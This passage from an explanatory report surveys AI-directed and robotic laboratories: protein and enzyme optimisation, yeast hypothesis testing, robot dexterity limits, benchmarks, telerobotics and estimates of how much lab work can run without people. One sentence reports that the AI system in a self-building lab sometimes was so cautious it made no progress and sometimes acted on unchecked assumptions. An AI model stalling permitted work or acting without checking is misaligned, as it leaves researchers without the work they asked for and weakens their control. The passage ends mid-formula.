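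Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal". Michigan Public (2026) reported that the paper had not been peer reviewed by June 2026, and everyone who wrote it had worked for one of the two companies that paid for the work. The measurements are still fairly believable, because the recipes are public and other labs can try them, and they show that a language model can direct one well-prepared workflow on a large scale. When the team used one of the new mixtures to make twelve other proteins, only six formed in large enough amounts to show up on a standard gel.

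### Enzymes at Strateos

SAMPLE used a cloud lab for a smaller search, for versions of a sugar-cutting enzyme that would survive higher temperatures. Jacob Rapp, Bennett Bremer and Philip Romero of the University of Wisconsin–Madison published it in 2024. Four copies of the search program worked separately, each choosing new enzymes based on its own earlier results. Robots joined ready-made pieces of DNA, used a cell-free mixture to make each enzyme, and heated it to find the temperature at which it stopped working.

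All four programs found enzymes that tolerated temperatures at least 12 °C higher than the ones they started from, but the programs were not compared with a team of protein engineers. All four searches seem to have run at Strateos, while people checked the best enzymes with ordinary bench methods. People had also designed the DNA pieces, which could combine into little more than a thousand different enzymes, so every new design used the same physical operations with different pieces.

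The review *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes a newer Chinese system, which Zhang and colleagues used to improve a DNA-copying enzyme for a sequencing machine. After three rounds, their best version made 37 per cent fewer sequencing errors than a commercial one. The share of successful designs rose from about 60 per cent to 65 and then 70. The system writes robot protocols from ordinary language, which could make it easier to set up for a different enzyme. SAMPLE and Zhang's system both give good evidence that robots can improve enzymes, provided that people have already developed a reliable test for the property of interest.

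### Hypotheses about yeast

Ross King, who built the robot scientist Adam, is also the senior author of a 2026 study from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The study's system searches for explanations as well as better recipes. According to The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, the team gave it about 60,000 facts about baker's yeast. A program searched these for logical rules, which the researchers combined with measurements of the chemicals inside yeast cells to produce 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

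The researchers chose to test hypotheses about five of the amino acids. A language model helped design the experiments and turned them into instructions for the machines. Robots then grew yeast with an added amino acid and a harmful chemical, tracked its growth and took samples. Another instrument measured the substances that had built up in the cells.

The experiment compared the combined treatment with each treatment alone. Suppose caffeine cuts growth to 60 per cent of normal and extra arginine cuts it to 95 per cent. If the two act independently, growth with both should be about 0.60 × 0.95 = 57 per cent of normal. A much lower result suggests that they reinforce each other. The Chalmers team did find that arginine made caffeine more harmful.

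Other predictions failed. Arginine did not protect yeast from lithium, and glutamate did not protect it from formic acid in the way the system had predicted. The researchers put the formic acid data back into the software, which suggested aminoadipate, a related substance. In the next test, growth in formic acid improved by about 7 per cent for each added millimole per litre of aminoadipate. The researchers believe nobody had shown this effect before.

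This demonstrates scientific reasoning better than a search for the cheapest mixture does, because a failed prediction led to a new hypothesis that then passed a test. The demonstration is small, though, since the tested hypotheses all concerned simple chemical effects on one very well-known organism, and most of the 1,933 remain only candidates. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* notes that manual experiments later confirmed Adam's conclusions, and the aminoadipate result deserves the same check.

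People set the system's scientific scope and safety limits. They also restocked supplies and moved plates between workstations, a job that robots do at Ginkgo.

### Why these experiments suited robots

AutoDNA, Ginkgo, SAMPLE and the Chalmers lab spent most of their machine time moving small volumes of liquid. The software could change the experiment by changing what went into each well or tube, while the robots' movements stayed almost the same. Ginkgo's 36,000 mixtures are therefore weak evidence that its lab could run many other kinds of experiment.

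The robots also depended on people to keep the experiment in a convenient form. Ginkgo's staff took over when the mixtures had to go into tubes. The green protein was easy to measure because it glows by itself. For the twelve other proteins, the team had to attach a small tag that produces light, or separate them on a gel. Checking whether a protein worked properly in a living cell would require yet another test.

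Quick results matter because the software can use only finished experiments to choose new ones. Each reaction in Ginkgo's lab took 20 hours, so a round could in principle take a day or two, but each of the six rounds took weeks and included many plates. A search program can succeed with fewer experiments if it chooses them well. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes a 2021 project in which a company's software remotely controlled robots in a government laboratory to improve a test of enzyme activity. The project succeeded after trying only 7 per cent of the possible combinations.

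### Growing delicate cells

Human and animal cells are harder to handle. Many are adherent, meaning they grow attached to the bottom of a dish. Someone has to replace the liquid above them every few days without scraping them off, and loosen them with an enzyme when the dish gets crowded. Too much force kills the cells, and a single stray bacterium can ruin weeks of work. Stem cells are especially hard to handle because rough or badly timed handling can turn them into the wrong type of cell.

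In 2022 Genki Kanda and colleagues in Japan used a two-armed robot to turn human stem cells into retinal pigment cells, which support the light-sensing cells of the eye. Surgeons have transplanted such cells into patients with failing sight. The robot used pipettes and dishes much like those on an ordinary lab bench, and a Bayesian optimisation program adjusted the timing, the chemical doses and how the robot handled the cells.

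The system tested 143 sets of conditions in 111 days. The best set scored 88 per cent higher than the robot's results before the search. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* calls the work an impressive demonstration of long-term culture without contamination. The experiment is probably the best evidence that robots can do delicate biology, because the cells had to survive weeks of handling.

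Even here, software could score each dish from a photograph, because retinal pigment cells turn brown as they mature. The team tested a little over one set of conditions a day, compared with about 200 at Ginkgo. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science, and that autonomous labs can remove it. They can remove the wait for someone to be free to do the work, but stem cells still take weeks to mature.

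Kanda's robot had general-purpose arms, but it succeeded because people carefully prepared one procedure. They had to translate a skilled worker's movements into exact positions, speeds and angles before the search could improve on them. To grow heart muscle instead, the team could keep the robot and much of its software but would need a new procedure, a new way to score the cells and probably months more tuning.

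## Which laboratory tasks still defeat robots, and what is being tried?

With enough of the kind of preparation that Kanda's robot needed, engineers can get an arm to perform a great many laboratory operations at least once. The difficulty is in repeating an operation successfully hundreds of times, on objects that differ slightly each time, without anyone retuning the program. The causes are mostly physical and vary by operation.

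### Materials that will not behave

Consider weighing out 5 milligrams of a fine powder. Each grain has a weight, which pulls it out of the dispenser, and it also sticks to whatever it touches. For a grain of diameter $d$, the weight grows with $d^3$ but the stickiness only with $d$, so

$$\frac{\text{stickiness}}{\text{weight}} \propto \frac{d}{d^3} = \frac{1}{d^2}.$$

Grains 10 micrometres across cling a hundred times as strongly, relative to their weight, as grains 100 micrometres across, so fine powder hangs in clumps and then falls all at once. A dispenser may tap five times without releasing any powder, then drop 20 milligrams on the sixth. Humidity and static electricity change the stickiness, so yesterday's settings may not work today. A person watches the powder and taps more gently once it starts to move.

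*The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* (Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia, 2026) cites a robot that learned by trial and error to weigh powders, training under randomly varied conditions. It could then weigh different powders to different target masses with good precision.

Thick liquids cause a slower version of the same problem. Glycerol, which is roughly a thousand times as viscous as water, keeps flowing into a pipette tip after the plunger has stopped, and some of it sticks to the wall when the rest comes out. A machine that lifts the tip too early draws in air and delivers too little.

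A pellet is the soft lump of cells or DNA that a centrifuge leaves at the bottom of a tube. Somebody has to draw off the liquid above without sucking up the pellet, which may be too small to see. Its size varies with the sample, and its position depends on how the tube sat in the rotor.

### Objects made for fingers

A screw cap must descend by exactly one thread spacing per turn while staying in line with the neck of the vial. If it tilts, the threads cross and the cap jams before it seals. People feel this in their fingertips and back the cap off half a turn.

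In an earlier project, a two-armed robot capped vials without any sensing, which presumably worked because every vial was identical and in a known place. *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* (2025) describes an attempt to cap the same vials with a single arm. The robot uses several kinds of sensor and is controlled by a behaviour tree, a program that chooses each action based on current conditions.

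Plastic bags are harder for robots to handle than caps. A bag has no fixed shape and its two sides cling together, so an engineer cannot give the robot a position for the opening.

Laboratory instruments have catches, lids and switches positioned for human hands. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a robot load a plate into the sample drawer of an HPLC machine. The robot had to release a spring-loaded catch, pull the drawer along its line of travel, detect how far it had opened, and place the plate to within a fraction of a millimetre. The cameras had a poor view inside the drawer, and its curved inner surface left few good places to push.

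### Soft and living samples

Dissection is hard for robots because soft tissue moves when touched. A technician removing a mouse's spleen holds the surrounding tissue taut with forceps, cuts with the other hand and adjusts both as the tissue stretches. If a robot measures the tissue's position beforehand, that measurement is wrong as soon as the blade presses down. Stiffness also varies between animals. Live animals also move on their own, and a grip firm enough to hold a struggling mouse can injure it.

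*Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025) states that current robots cannot do delicate work on biological specimens or precisely assemble complicated apparatus. This is a general judgement, not a test result. Kanda's stem-cell work is a partial exception, but those cells grew on the flat bottom of a dish whose position the robot knew. A robot operating on an organ inside an animal would have neither a flat surface nor a known position to work from.

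### Judging by sight and touch

Robots can perform some operations easily but have trouble judging the result. To check that a solid has dissolved, a chemist tilts the flask against the light and looks for specks. Many robots locate objects with depth cameras, which rely on light returning from a surface. Clear glass lets most of that light through, so the camera may measure the distance to the bench behind the flask. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia describe newer vision software that can detect transparent glassware without markers stuck to it. Judging the contents is a further problem.

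Touch matters most where parts fit closely. Suppose a vial stands in a hole of depth $L$ that is wider than the vial by a small gap $g$. The vial can tilt only by about

$$\theta \approx \frac{g}{L}$$

before it touches the hole on both sides, once near the top and once near the bottom. With a gap of 0.2 millimetres and a depth of 20 millimetres, the limit is 0.01 radians, or a little over half a degree. Past that angle, a harder pull mostly presses the glass more firmly against the hole. A person feels the resistance and wiggles the vial free. A camera on the robot's wrist is unlikely to show an error of half a degree. Bai and colleagues found that their robot could do fine insertion only after they gave it force and torque sensors, which registered contact that the cameras had missed.

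### Noticing that something has gone wrong

People in a lab also deal with unexpected faults. A robot usually continues with its programmed steps, so after dropping a vial it may still go through the motions of capping, shaking and measuring it.

To recover from a fault, a robot has to work out what the fault has changed. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, gives the example of loading a centrifuge. Two tubes of equal mass have to sit in opposite slots, because an unbalanced rotor shakes. In a rotor with 12 slots, a robot that puts the first tube in slot 1 should put the second in slot 7. If the first tube slips into slot 2, the second belongs in slot 8. If the first tube never went in properly, the robot has to seat it before loading the second. Each of these choices is easy for a person looking at the rotor, but a robot following a fixed list of positions would put the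 second tube in slot 7 every time.

Bai and colleagues found that some of their devices failed without returning an error, so the AI system in charge could not tell success from failure.

Catching faults is worth a great deal in a long protocol. If each operation succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, a protocol of 200 operations finishes without a fault in

$$0.999^{200} \approx 82\%$$

of runs. If the robot can detect and repair nine out of ten faults, each operation in effect succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, and the figure rises to 98 per cent. The lab would otherwise have to make every machine ten times as reliable to get the same result.

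Progress on recovering from errors has been slower than on detecting them. Some researchers speak of "dark laboratories", which would run for long periods with nobody present and handle their own faults. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) cites the error-inspection module LIRA as a step towards them but calls robust recovery "still immature".

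Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia reached a similar view more systematically. Their ADePT scheme scores laboratory robots on adaptability and learning, dexterity, perception, and task complexity, so it covers the physical side of the work, which Le Houx's levels of autonomy do not. They applied it to published accounts of real robots and ran no trials of their own. Most of the systems that link instruments together followed scripts in fixed layouts and had little perception or ability to handle errors, but they worked reliably as long as their surroundings stayed the same.

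### Removing the need for dexterity

The oldest way to deal with a task that robots can't do is to change the task. A-Lab, for example, replaced the chemist's spatula with a mesh and a flat disc. Similarly, a machine can seal a 96-well plate with a sheet of film instead of 96 caps.

The University of Amsterdam's RoboChem goes further and has no robot arm, because nothing has to be gripped, opened or put down. Pumps push the chemicals through narrow tubing, past a lamp that drives the reaction and into an instrument that measures the product. An optimisation program then chooses the conditions for the next run.

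Liquid in a tube is also far easier to predict than an object in a gripper. Bai and colleagues had an AI system calculate when a slug of solvent in a later version, RoboChem-Flex, would reach points further down the tubing. In 12 test runs of 5 to 10 minutes each, the predictions were off by less than 1.4 seconds. Those runs used a single clean solvent, with the lamp turned off. Solids, however, can block narrow tubing.

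Redesign is probably still the best choice for any operation that a lab will repeat thousands of times, but the resulting machine can do little else. RoboChem, as Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia point out, cannot rearrange itself for a different task. Every redesign also adds to the set-up cost, so under the break-even rule it is harder to justify when the protocol keeps changing.

Flexible hardware alone does not solve this. Laboratory robot arms of the 1980s already had interchangeable tools, and some had simple force sensors to check their grip. Few labs bought these arms because they were expensive and adapted badly to new procedures.

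### Teaching arms to see and move

A second approach is to make the robot more capable without changing the bench. Much of this work uses vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model learns from demonstrations, typically recordings of a person steering the robot through the task, so an engineer doesn't have to type in coordinates.

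Robots are becoming more humanlike in shape, because benches and instruments suit human height and reach. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) describes a wheeled robot with two arms, a head and a body that moves up and down. It has five cameras on its head, chest and wrists, and takes 31 further measurements of its joints, grippers and base. It can swap its fingertips for differently shaped ones to grip ordinary instruments without anyone rebuilding them.

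Several benchmarks now test robots on laboratory work. AutoBio simulates biological instruments with working controls. Labimus simulates a humanoid robot in a chemistry lab and scores both whether it finishes a task and how accurately it measures. *LabDex* (2026) covers both simulated and real robots, and builds up from single skills to complete workflows to test how well the skills combine. RoboChemist is a control system developed for physical robot arms. One model plans the chemistry, monitors the result, and marks targets on the camera image for a second model that moves the arms.

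*Labference* shows in more detail where such systems fail. In its first experiment, run entirely in simulation, a sample of unknown mass sat on a balance, and a robot arm had to bring the reading up to a target by adding one of four weights, marked 10, 20, 50 and 100 grams. If the display showed 130 grams and the target was 180, the arm had to add the 50-gram weight. The reading then had to stay within 1 gram of the target for three seconds.

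The researchers trained two vision-language-action models on 180 demonstrations. They also tried a system in which a GPT model controlled the arm.

| System | Trials | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, from Physical Intelligence | 50 | 10 | 8 |
| GR00T N1.5, from Nvidia | 50 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-driven control | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The two trained models did no better than picking one of the four weights at random, which would be right about a quarter of the time. In one trial the display showed 170 grams and the target was 180. π0.5 moved the 100-gram weight to the balance without trouble, but only 10 more grams were needed. In some runs the models seemed biased toward the same weight whatever the display showed.

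π0.5's handling looks better when judged separately from its choices. It completed the task in 8 of the 10 trials in which it chose correctly, the same score as the GPT-driven system. The GPT system's failures came from poor grips, which let the weight slip or fall. With only ten trials, a score of 8 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 50 to 94 per cent. The GPT trials also varied the starting conditions differently, so the two scores are not a fair comparison of the systems.

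The GPT system needed about 30 minutes of computation per trial for some 50 seconds of movement. At that speed it could place fewer than 50 weights a day. The simulation paused while the model computed, but a real experiment would continue, and an evaporating solvent or a cell culture out of its incubator would change long before the arm moved.

### Taking over from a distance

In telerobotics, a person steers the robot remotely and supplies the judgement it lacks. Nuclear facilities have long used it to keep people away from dangerous material, and A-Lab's students already fix some faults from home. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues tested how well beginners could steer a real robot arm at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California (*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, 2026).

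Six men with little experience of remote control made 86 attempts to repair three staged faults. They watched through a camera on the robot arm's wrist and steered the arm with a 3D mouse, a knob that the user can push, pull, tilt and twist.

In the first fault, a transfer had stopped halfway, and the operator had to lift a vial out of a snug holder and move it to another. In the second, a vial holder was missing, and the operator had to find it and put it back. In the third, the robot had dropped a vial, and the operator had to tilt the arm to pick it up from the bench. An attempt failed if the arm hit something, stretched too far or pushed hard enough to trigger its safety stop.

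Operators succeeded in 70.5 per cent of attempts when the knob controlled all six ways the gripper could move and turn, and in 80.4 per cent when separate buttons handled two of the rotations. With the snug holder, the buttons raised the success rate from 71 to 86 per cent because operators no longer tilted the vial by accident when they pulled the knob upwards. The calculation above suggests that half a degree of tilt can jam a vial.

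The difference of 10 percentage points between the controls could easily be luck, since each set had about 43 attempts and the gap amounts to four or five of them. The gains reported for the three faults (15, 6 and 22 points) average about 14, which does not match the overall gain of 10. The evidence on speed is stronger, since operators finished about 26 seconds sooner with the separate buttons.

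Many of the failures came from the geometry of the arm. The speed of the gripper, $v$, depends on the speeds of the joints, $\dot q$, through

$$v = J(q)\,\dot q,$$

where the matrix $J(q)$ changes with the joint angles $q$. In certain positions, known as singularities, no combination of joint movements can push the gripper in a particular direction. A person's outstretched arm has the same problem when it tries to reach further. Near a singularity, even a small movement of the gripper may require the joints to spin very fast. Operators can easily steer into one without noticing, because the wrist camera shows the vial and not the arm.

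People quickly learned to avoid these positions. In a second study, eight operators each made 12 attempts to steer around obstacles and line the camera up with a marker. Fewer than half of the attempts in the first two rounds succeeded, but everyone succeeded on the sixth. Wu and colleagues then showed them two recommended routes. Average times later fell from 77 seconds to about 40, though practice may explain much of the improvement.

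In a single final demonstration, with no success rate reported, an operator used the arm to wipe up a mock chemical spill, tidy glassware, throw away sharp waste and clean a whiteboard. The arm was an ordinary industrial model with a simple gripper, and it gave the operator no touch feedback. This hardware was still good enough for such chores when a person did the seeing and deciding.

Telerobotics lets an operator help without travelling to the lab, but someone still has to be available. Many labs could share one operator if each had one fault a night, but a lab that needed help with every tenth vial would save little labour, because a beginner with a 3D mouse is slower than a technician at the bench and fails more often.

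### A laboratory that writes its own procedures

Bai and colleagues combined several of these approaches in November 2026. In their "self-building laboratory", OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does much of an automation engineer's usual work.

A researcher supplies a scientific goal, photographs of the room and details of the instruments. The AI system builds a digital twin, a simulated copy of the lab, and works out which operations the robots cannot yet perform. It plans each missing movement in the twin. Because the twin is never accurate enough for a close fit, the system then practises on the real robot, using cameras and force sensors to correct the movement. To put a plate into a tight holder, for instance, the robot lowers the plate until the force sensors detect contact, shifts it sideways and continues lowering it once the resistance drops.

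| Task | Where it ran | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| Making quantum dots, tiny glowing crystals, in a 96-well plate | Real equipment | Sent 236 commands to a liquid handler, then moved, sealed and loaded the plate in 19 stages |
| Loading a plate into the HPLC drawer | Real equipment | Made 28 arm movements and 4 gripper actions |
| Adding a missing vial holder to a stirring device | Real equipment | Designed and 3D-printed the holder, fitted it with one arm and used it |
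| Running ten light-driven reactions on RoboChem-Flex | Real equipment, under expert supervision | Worked out the pumping procedures and ran them |
| Preparing solutions at two workstations, with a mobile robot between them | Simulation | Coordinated several robots and designed a vial rack |
| Carrying a sample through a building to another floor | Simulation | Sent a mobile robot along corridors and into a lift |

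The vial holder is another example of removing the need for dexterity, but here the AI system did the redesign. The quantum-dot run was the most complete experiment, but people still mixed the stock solutions by hand, pipetted them into the starting plate and approved the plan.

A completed run in these demonstrations shows that a sequence is possible, but not how often it works. The drawer and the holder are still good evidence on the difficult part of the problem, because both involved real contact between closely fitting objects.

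People also had to step in during development. On RoboChem-Flex, an operator helped set how deep a needle should go into a vial, because the depth could not be determined from the camera images. The system sometimes acted on assumptions it should have checked, and at other times was so cautious that it made no progress. When its AI agents disagreed, they sometimes went back and forth until a person intervened.

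Bai and colleagues' system, like the GPT system in *Labference*, was too slow to control every movement during an experiment, so they had it save each successful sequence as an ordinary program, with sensor checks and instructions for common faults. The program runs without the language model and calls it only when something unexpected happens. The finished lab therefore works much like a conventional automated one, but it may cost less to set up because software has done more of the engineering.

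### What happens with an unfamiliar task?

The two trained models in *Labference* had learned the movement but not its purpose, so they failed when the task changed even slightly. The GPT-driven system handled the changing numbers, but only in simulation.

The HPLC drawer is the strongest result on real equipment. The robot learned to use a mechanism designed for human hands, but it needed repeated physical trials and a force sensor. A lab with the same machine could start from the saved program but would have to check it on its own bench. A lab whose drawer had a different catch would probably need new trials. That might still be much quicker than hiring an engineer, but Bai and colleagues have not yet shown this. They say their next step is to measure whether each round of learning reduces the engineering and human help needed for the next task. Without that measurement, it is hard to say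 whether such a system would need an afternoon or a month of supervised practice to learn an unfamiliar operation.

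## What fraction of real protocols can run without human hands?

Nobody seems to have measured this fraction on a representative sample of protocols. Published figures that might appear to answer the question range from under 0.05 per cent to 89 per cent, but both of these come from one study, which counted a different thing for each.

Suppose a protocol has 20 operations, and a lab's robots can do all of them except unscrewing an odd-sized bottle. The robots cover 95 per cent of the operations but can't complete the protocol, because the run stops at the bottle. If someone has to stand by all afternoon to open it, the robots save hardly any working hours. If the lab employs an operator and counts that person's work as its own, it covers the whole protocol. A customer whose project also needs a microscope that the lab lacks still can't finish it there.

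Labs seldom say which of these they mean. Smith and colleagues call Ginkgo's cloud laboratory "fully automated", although people loaded and unloaded its robots.

### What the published estimates count

The main estimate comes from *Indicators for the use of robotic labs in basic biomedical research* (Groth and Cox, 2017). In March 2017 Groth and Cox, who worked at the scientific publisher Elsevier, listed 107 methods that the cloud labs Transcriptic and Emerald offered or said they would soon offer, and matched 74 of them to a standard medical vocabulary. They then used two programs, SoDA and MetaMap, to search 1,628 biomedical papers for the names of laboratory methods, and counted how many of each paper's methods were on the cloud labs' list.

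| Share of a paper's methods that the cloud labs offered | Papers, according to SoDA | Papers, according to MetaMap |
|---|---|---|
| At least one method | 86% | 89% |
| More than half | 56% | 11% |
| More than three quarters | 15% | 0.2% |
| All of them | 3% | Under 0.05% |

The top row is a very weak test. A paper passes if it mentions PCR, the standard way of copying DNA, even if the rest of the work was done in live mice. Groth and Cox write that nearly 90 per cent of the *methods* have some automated equivalent, but that figure is a share of papers. Of the 387 different methods SoDA recognised, 291 were apparently not on the list, so only about a quarter were.

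The bottom row comes closer to measuring protocol coverage, but the two programs' results differ widely. SoDA's 3 per cent is about 49 papers. MetaMap's figure is less than one paper, so it presumably found none. Programs of this kind had scored only 0.4 to 0.6 in earlier tests, on a scale where 1 means finding every term with no false matches.

Several features of the method lower the figure in the bottom row. A paper usually reports several protocols, and one missing method disqualifies all of them. The vocabulary also includes "observation" and "data collection", which no cloud lab would list as a service. MetaMap found "observation" in 1,001 of the papers. Some real gaps have closed since 2017. Mass spectrometry was the second most common missing method, and Emerald now offers it.

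Other features of the study raise the figures. The list included methods that the companies had only promised. If a lab offered a method, Groth and Cox assumed that it also offered every variant filed under that method in the vocabulary. They could not check how samples would get from one method to the next, or whether a lab could do the small steps that papers leave out because every trained researcher knows them. They also describe these labs as fully robotic, but Emerald's operators do much of the handling, so the estimate fits a lab with operators better than one without them. Groth and Cox think they underestimated coverage, which may be true if operators are allowed but is probably false if they are not.

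The only published figure for the share of single operations that are automated seems to come from a magazine survey, Laboratory Equipment's *Lab Automation Focuses on Analysis* (2012). Labs with some automation had automated about 17 per cent of their operations on average, and 15 per cent of respondents put their share above 30 per cent. The article gives no sample size, doesn't define an operation, and leaves labs with no automation out of the average. The survey is useful mainly as a record of how little automation many labs had in 2012.

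No comparable figure seems to exist for working hours, and many labs could not supply one. To estimate how many hours of handwork its robots replace, a lab needs to know how often they run. R&D World cites a 2025 survey for the company MachineQ in which 56 per cent of labs tracked equipment use by hand and 14 per cent had no system for tracking it.

Arias and Taylor come closest to testing how much of one project's needs a cloud lab can meet. Emerald could take over much of the labour of their DNA origami work, but not the microscope imaging. They also mention equipment that supports "90% of typically requested functions", but this is a hypothetical to explain how researchers with unusual needs get left out, not a measurement of Emerald.

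Technology Networks' *Never Set Foot in the Lab Again* promises that the best-equipped cloud labs can perform "any basic experiment", and Emerald has promised "all standard" ones. Neither specifies which experiments those are, so readers can't calculate a percentage from these claims.

Ginkgo Bioworks may soon have better data. When it opened its cloud lab in 2026, it announced EstiMate, a program that reads a protocol in ordinary language and assesses whether the lab's machines can run it. The share of submitted protocols that pass would be useful, although people probably submit protocols they expect a robot can run. Ginkgo does not appear to have published this figure.

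A proper measurement would start with protocols drawn at random from ordinary research. Technicians would write down every operation, including the unpublished ones, and a lab would try to run each protocol while somebody counted the human interventions. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) does a small part of this by testing whether software can turn 34 tasks, at three levels of difficulty, into valid scripts for four makes of laboratory robot. But somebody still has to load the machine to run a valid script, and tasks written for such robots can't show how much laboratory work would suit them.

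### Could engineers automate nearly everything?

Automation engineers are more optimistic than these figures suggest. Some think that, with enough time and colleagues, they could automate nearly everything in an average biology lab. King is a little more cautious, judging that robots can do most but not all routine operations in chemistry and biology, and that they are still weak at moving materials around and recovering from faults. These are expert opinions and are not based on a count.

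*Automated photo-aligned liquid crystal elastomer film fabrication* describes a low-tech, home-built workstation for making films of liquid crystal elastomer, a rubbery material. It argues that large parts of research may be easier to automate than scientists like to admit. Building and calibrating a one-off machine can look like more work than the task itself, especially where labour is cheap, but motors, cameras and controllers are becoming easier to get.

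The equipment universities have installed is much more limited. Holland and Davies (2020), in *Automation in the Life Science Research Laboratory*, grade equipment on seven levels, from washing glassware by hand to machines that deal with their own problems. Most of what a research group would consider its expensive equipment is at level 5. These machines cost £500 to £60,000, do one task, such as spinning tubes or copying DNA, and generally need a lot of handling before and after. Most of them also do things that hands can't. A centrifuge, for example, spins tubes thousands of times a minute, so it replaces no handwork, and somebody still has to load it. A university can therefore spend heavily on machines and save very little labour.

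Liquid handlers replace handwork, but in universities many stand idle. erikaaldendeb calls them "notoriously underutilized". *Wanted*, a 2015 article, described general-purpose models as difficult to use and prone to crashing. In *Open-source personal pipetting robots with live-cell incubation and microscopy compatibility*, Dettinger, Kull and colleagues (2022) still found that robots needed lengthy programming by specialists, which did not suit labs whose small projects change constantly. *OSCAR*, a paper on another open-source robot, adds that service contracts and the manufacturer's own brand of chemicals can cost as much as the machine. These complaints are consistent with each other, but most come from people promoting an alternative, and without usage records it is impossible to say how many robots are idle.

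Under the break-even rule, a lab may have good reasons not to use a machine that works, so idle robots don't prove the engineers wrong. Machines can pour agar, a jelly on which bacteria grow, into hundreds of dishes an hour. That suits a hospital laboratory that uses thousands of dishes a week, but not a research group that uses 20. A robot could pour the dishes in either place, but only the hospital is likely to have one and save money with it.

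The magazine survey fits this explanation. When asked why labs had left some operations manual, 69 per cent of respondents cited cost-effectiveness and only 18 per cent cited the complexity of the process. The survey probably understates the technical obstacles, because respondents may not have given much thought to operations that no machine on the market could do.

Easier set-up would make more operations worth automating. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-5 turns a written protocol into robot instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks them. In one demonstration, the robot measured the protein in a set of samples by adding a dye to each well and shaking the plate for 30 seconds. The instructions passed the check at the first attempt, and the researcher only had to confirm them and start the run.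 The demonstration covers the part of the protocol done in the plate, and somebody presumably put the samples and dye within the robot's reach.

Many labs automate only part of a protocol. In DNA sequencing, MacNeil says in *The Latest in Lab Automation*, scientists may extract the DNA by hand and then use a liquid handler to dispense chemicals into plates. Automating more of the work takes more than adding machines. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* notes that systems built for one objective seldom work for another without re-engineering, and that clogs, solid particles and contamination can make them fail, though experienced technicians handle these problems routinely.

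### One protocol, operation by operation

A common teaching experiment shows where lab work depends on human hands. A student puts the gene for a green fluorescent protein into a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* and measures how brightly the cells glow. The gene comes on a ready-made plasmid that makes bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. The student mixes the plasmid with specially prepared cells, chills them, then briefly warms them, and a few of the cells take up the DNA. Only those few survive on agar containing the antibiotic, and by the next morning each has grown into a visible colony. The student moves some colonies into broth, grows them overnight and puts samples in a plate reader.

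The reader measures cloudiness as well as glow, because a well may be bright only because it holds more cells. If $F$ is the glow, $C$ is the cloudiness, and $F_0$ and $C_0$ are the readings from a well of plain broth, then

$$\text{glow per cell} \propto \frac{F - F_0}{C - C_0}.$$

Suppose a well has a glow of 5,200 and a cloudiness of 0.55, while plain broth has readings of 200 and 0.05. Subtracting the broth's readings and dividing glow by cloudiness gives the well a score of 5,000 ÷ 0.5 = 10,000. The student compares this score with that of cells that never received the gene.

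The table divides the experiment into 20 operations. The labels are a judgement about a well-equipped lab, which draws on two news reports. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes the liquid handlers, incubators and measuring instruments on Ginkgo's carts, and The Guardian reported that staff at Emerald were doing loading work.

| | Operation | Status |
|---|---|---|
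| 1 | Unpack the plasmid and the frozen cells and store them | Usually operators |
| 2 | Weigh, dissolve and sterilise the ingredients of the broth and agar | Usually operators |
| 3 | Pour the agar into dishes | Usually operators |
| 4 | Load cells, DNA, broth, pipette tips and dishes onto the machines | Usually operators |
| 5 | Thaw the cells on a cold block | Routine |
| 6 | Add the DNA to the cells | Routine |
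| 7 | Keep the mixture cold | Routine |
| 8 | Warm it briefly and cool it again | Routine |
| 9 | Add broth | Routine |
| 10 | Incubate the cells for an hour | Routine |
| 11 | Spread the cells over the agar | Usually operators |
| 12 | Incubate the dishes overnight | Routine |
| 13 | Pick separate colonies and put them in wells of broth | Routine, with a colony-picking machine |
| 14 | Seal the plate with a film that lets air through | Routine |
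| 15 | Shake the plate in a warm incubator overnight | Routine |
| 16 | Move samples to a plate for reading | Routine |
| 17 | Measure the glow | Routine |
| 18 | Measure the cloudiness | Routine |
| 19 | Remove, sterilise and throw away the living waste | Usually operators |
| 20 | Put right an unexpected fault, such as a spilled plate or contaminated broth | Unsolved |

Robots can routinely do 13 of the 20 operations, or 65 per cent. Only a lab with human operators could run the protocol.

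The percentage also depends on where the protocol begins and ends. A lab that buys ready-poured dishes and bottled broth skips operations 2 and 3, though that work has moved to the supplier's factory. If the count starts once an operator has loaded the machines and stops at the last reading, 14 operations remain and robots can do 13 of them, or 93 per cent. A provider could therefore quote 65 or 93 per cent for the same equipment.

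The operators' tasks come at the start and end of the protocol, except for spreading cells on agar. Specialised machines can do this too, or the lab can instead grow the cells directly in broth with the antibiotic. That produces a mixture of descendants from many cells, rather than a colony descended from one, but it may be good enough for a rough measurement of glow.

Unlike the others, the last operation isn't needed when a run goes well. It affects how long a lab can safely leave the machines alone, and so whether somebody has to be on call.

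People also did the bench work when OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* tested GPT-5 on a standard protocol for cloning, which means inserting DNA into cells that then copy it. GPT-5 suggested changes, and scientists at the start-up Red Queen Bio tried them and reported the results. The protocol became 79 times as efficient, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025). GPT-5 found this improvement even though, on a strict count, none of the trials ran without human hands.

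### How small gaps add up

A lab that can automate nearly every operation may still be unable to automate most protocols. If a lab can automate a share $p$ of all operations, and each operation in a protocol is an independent draw, the chance that it can automate all $n$ of them is

$$p^n.$$

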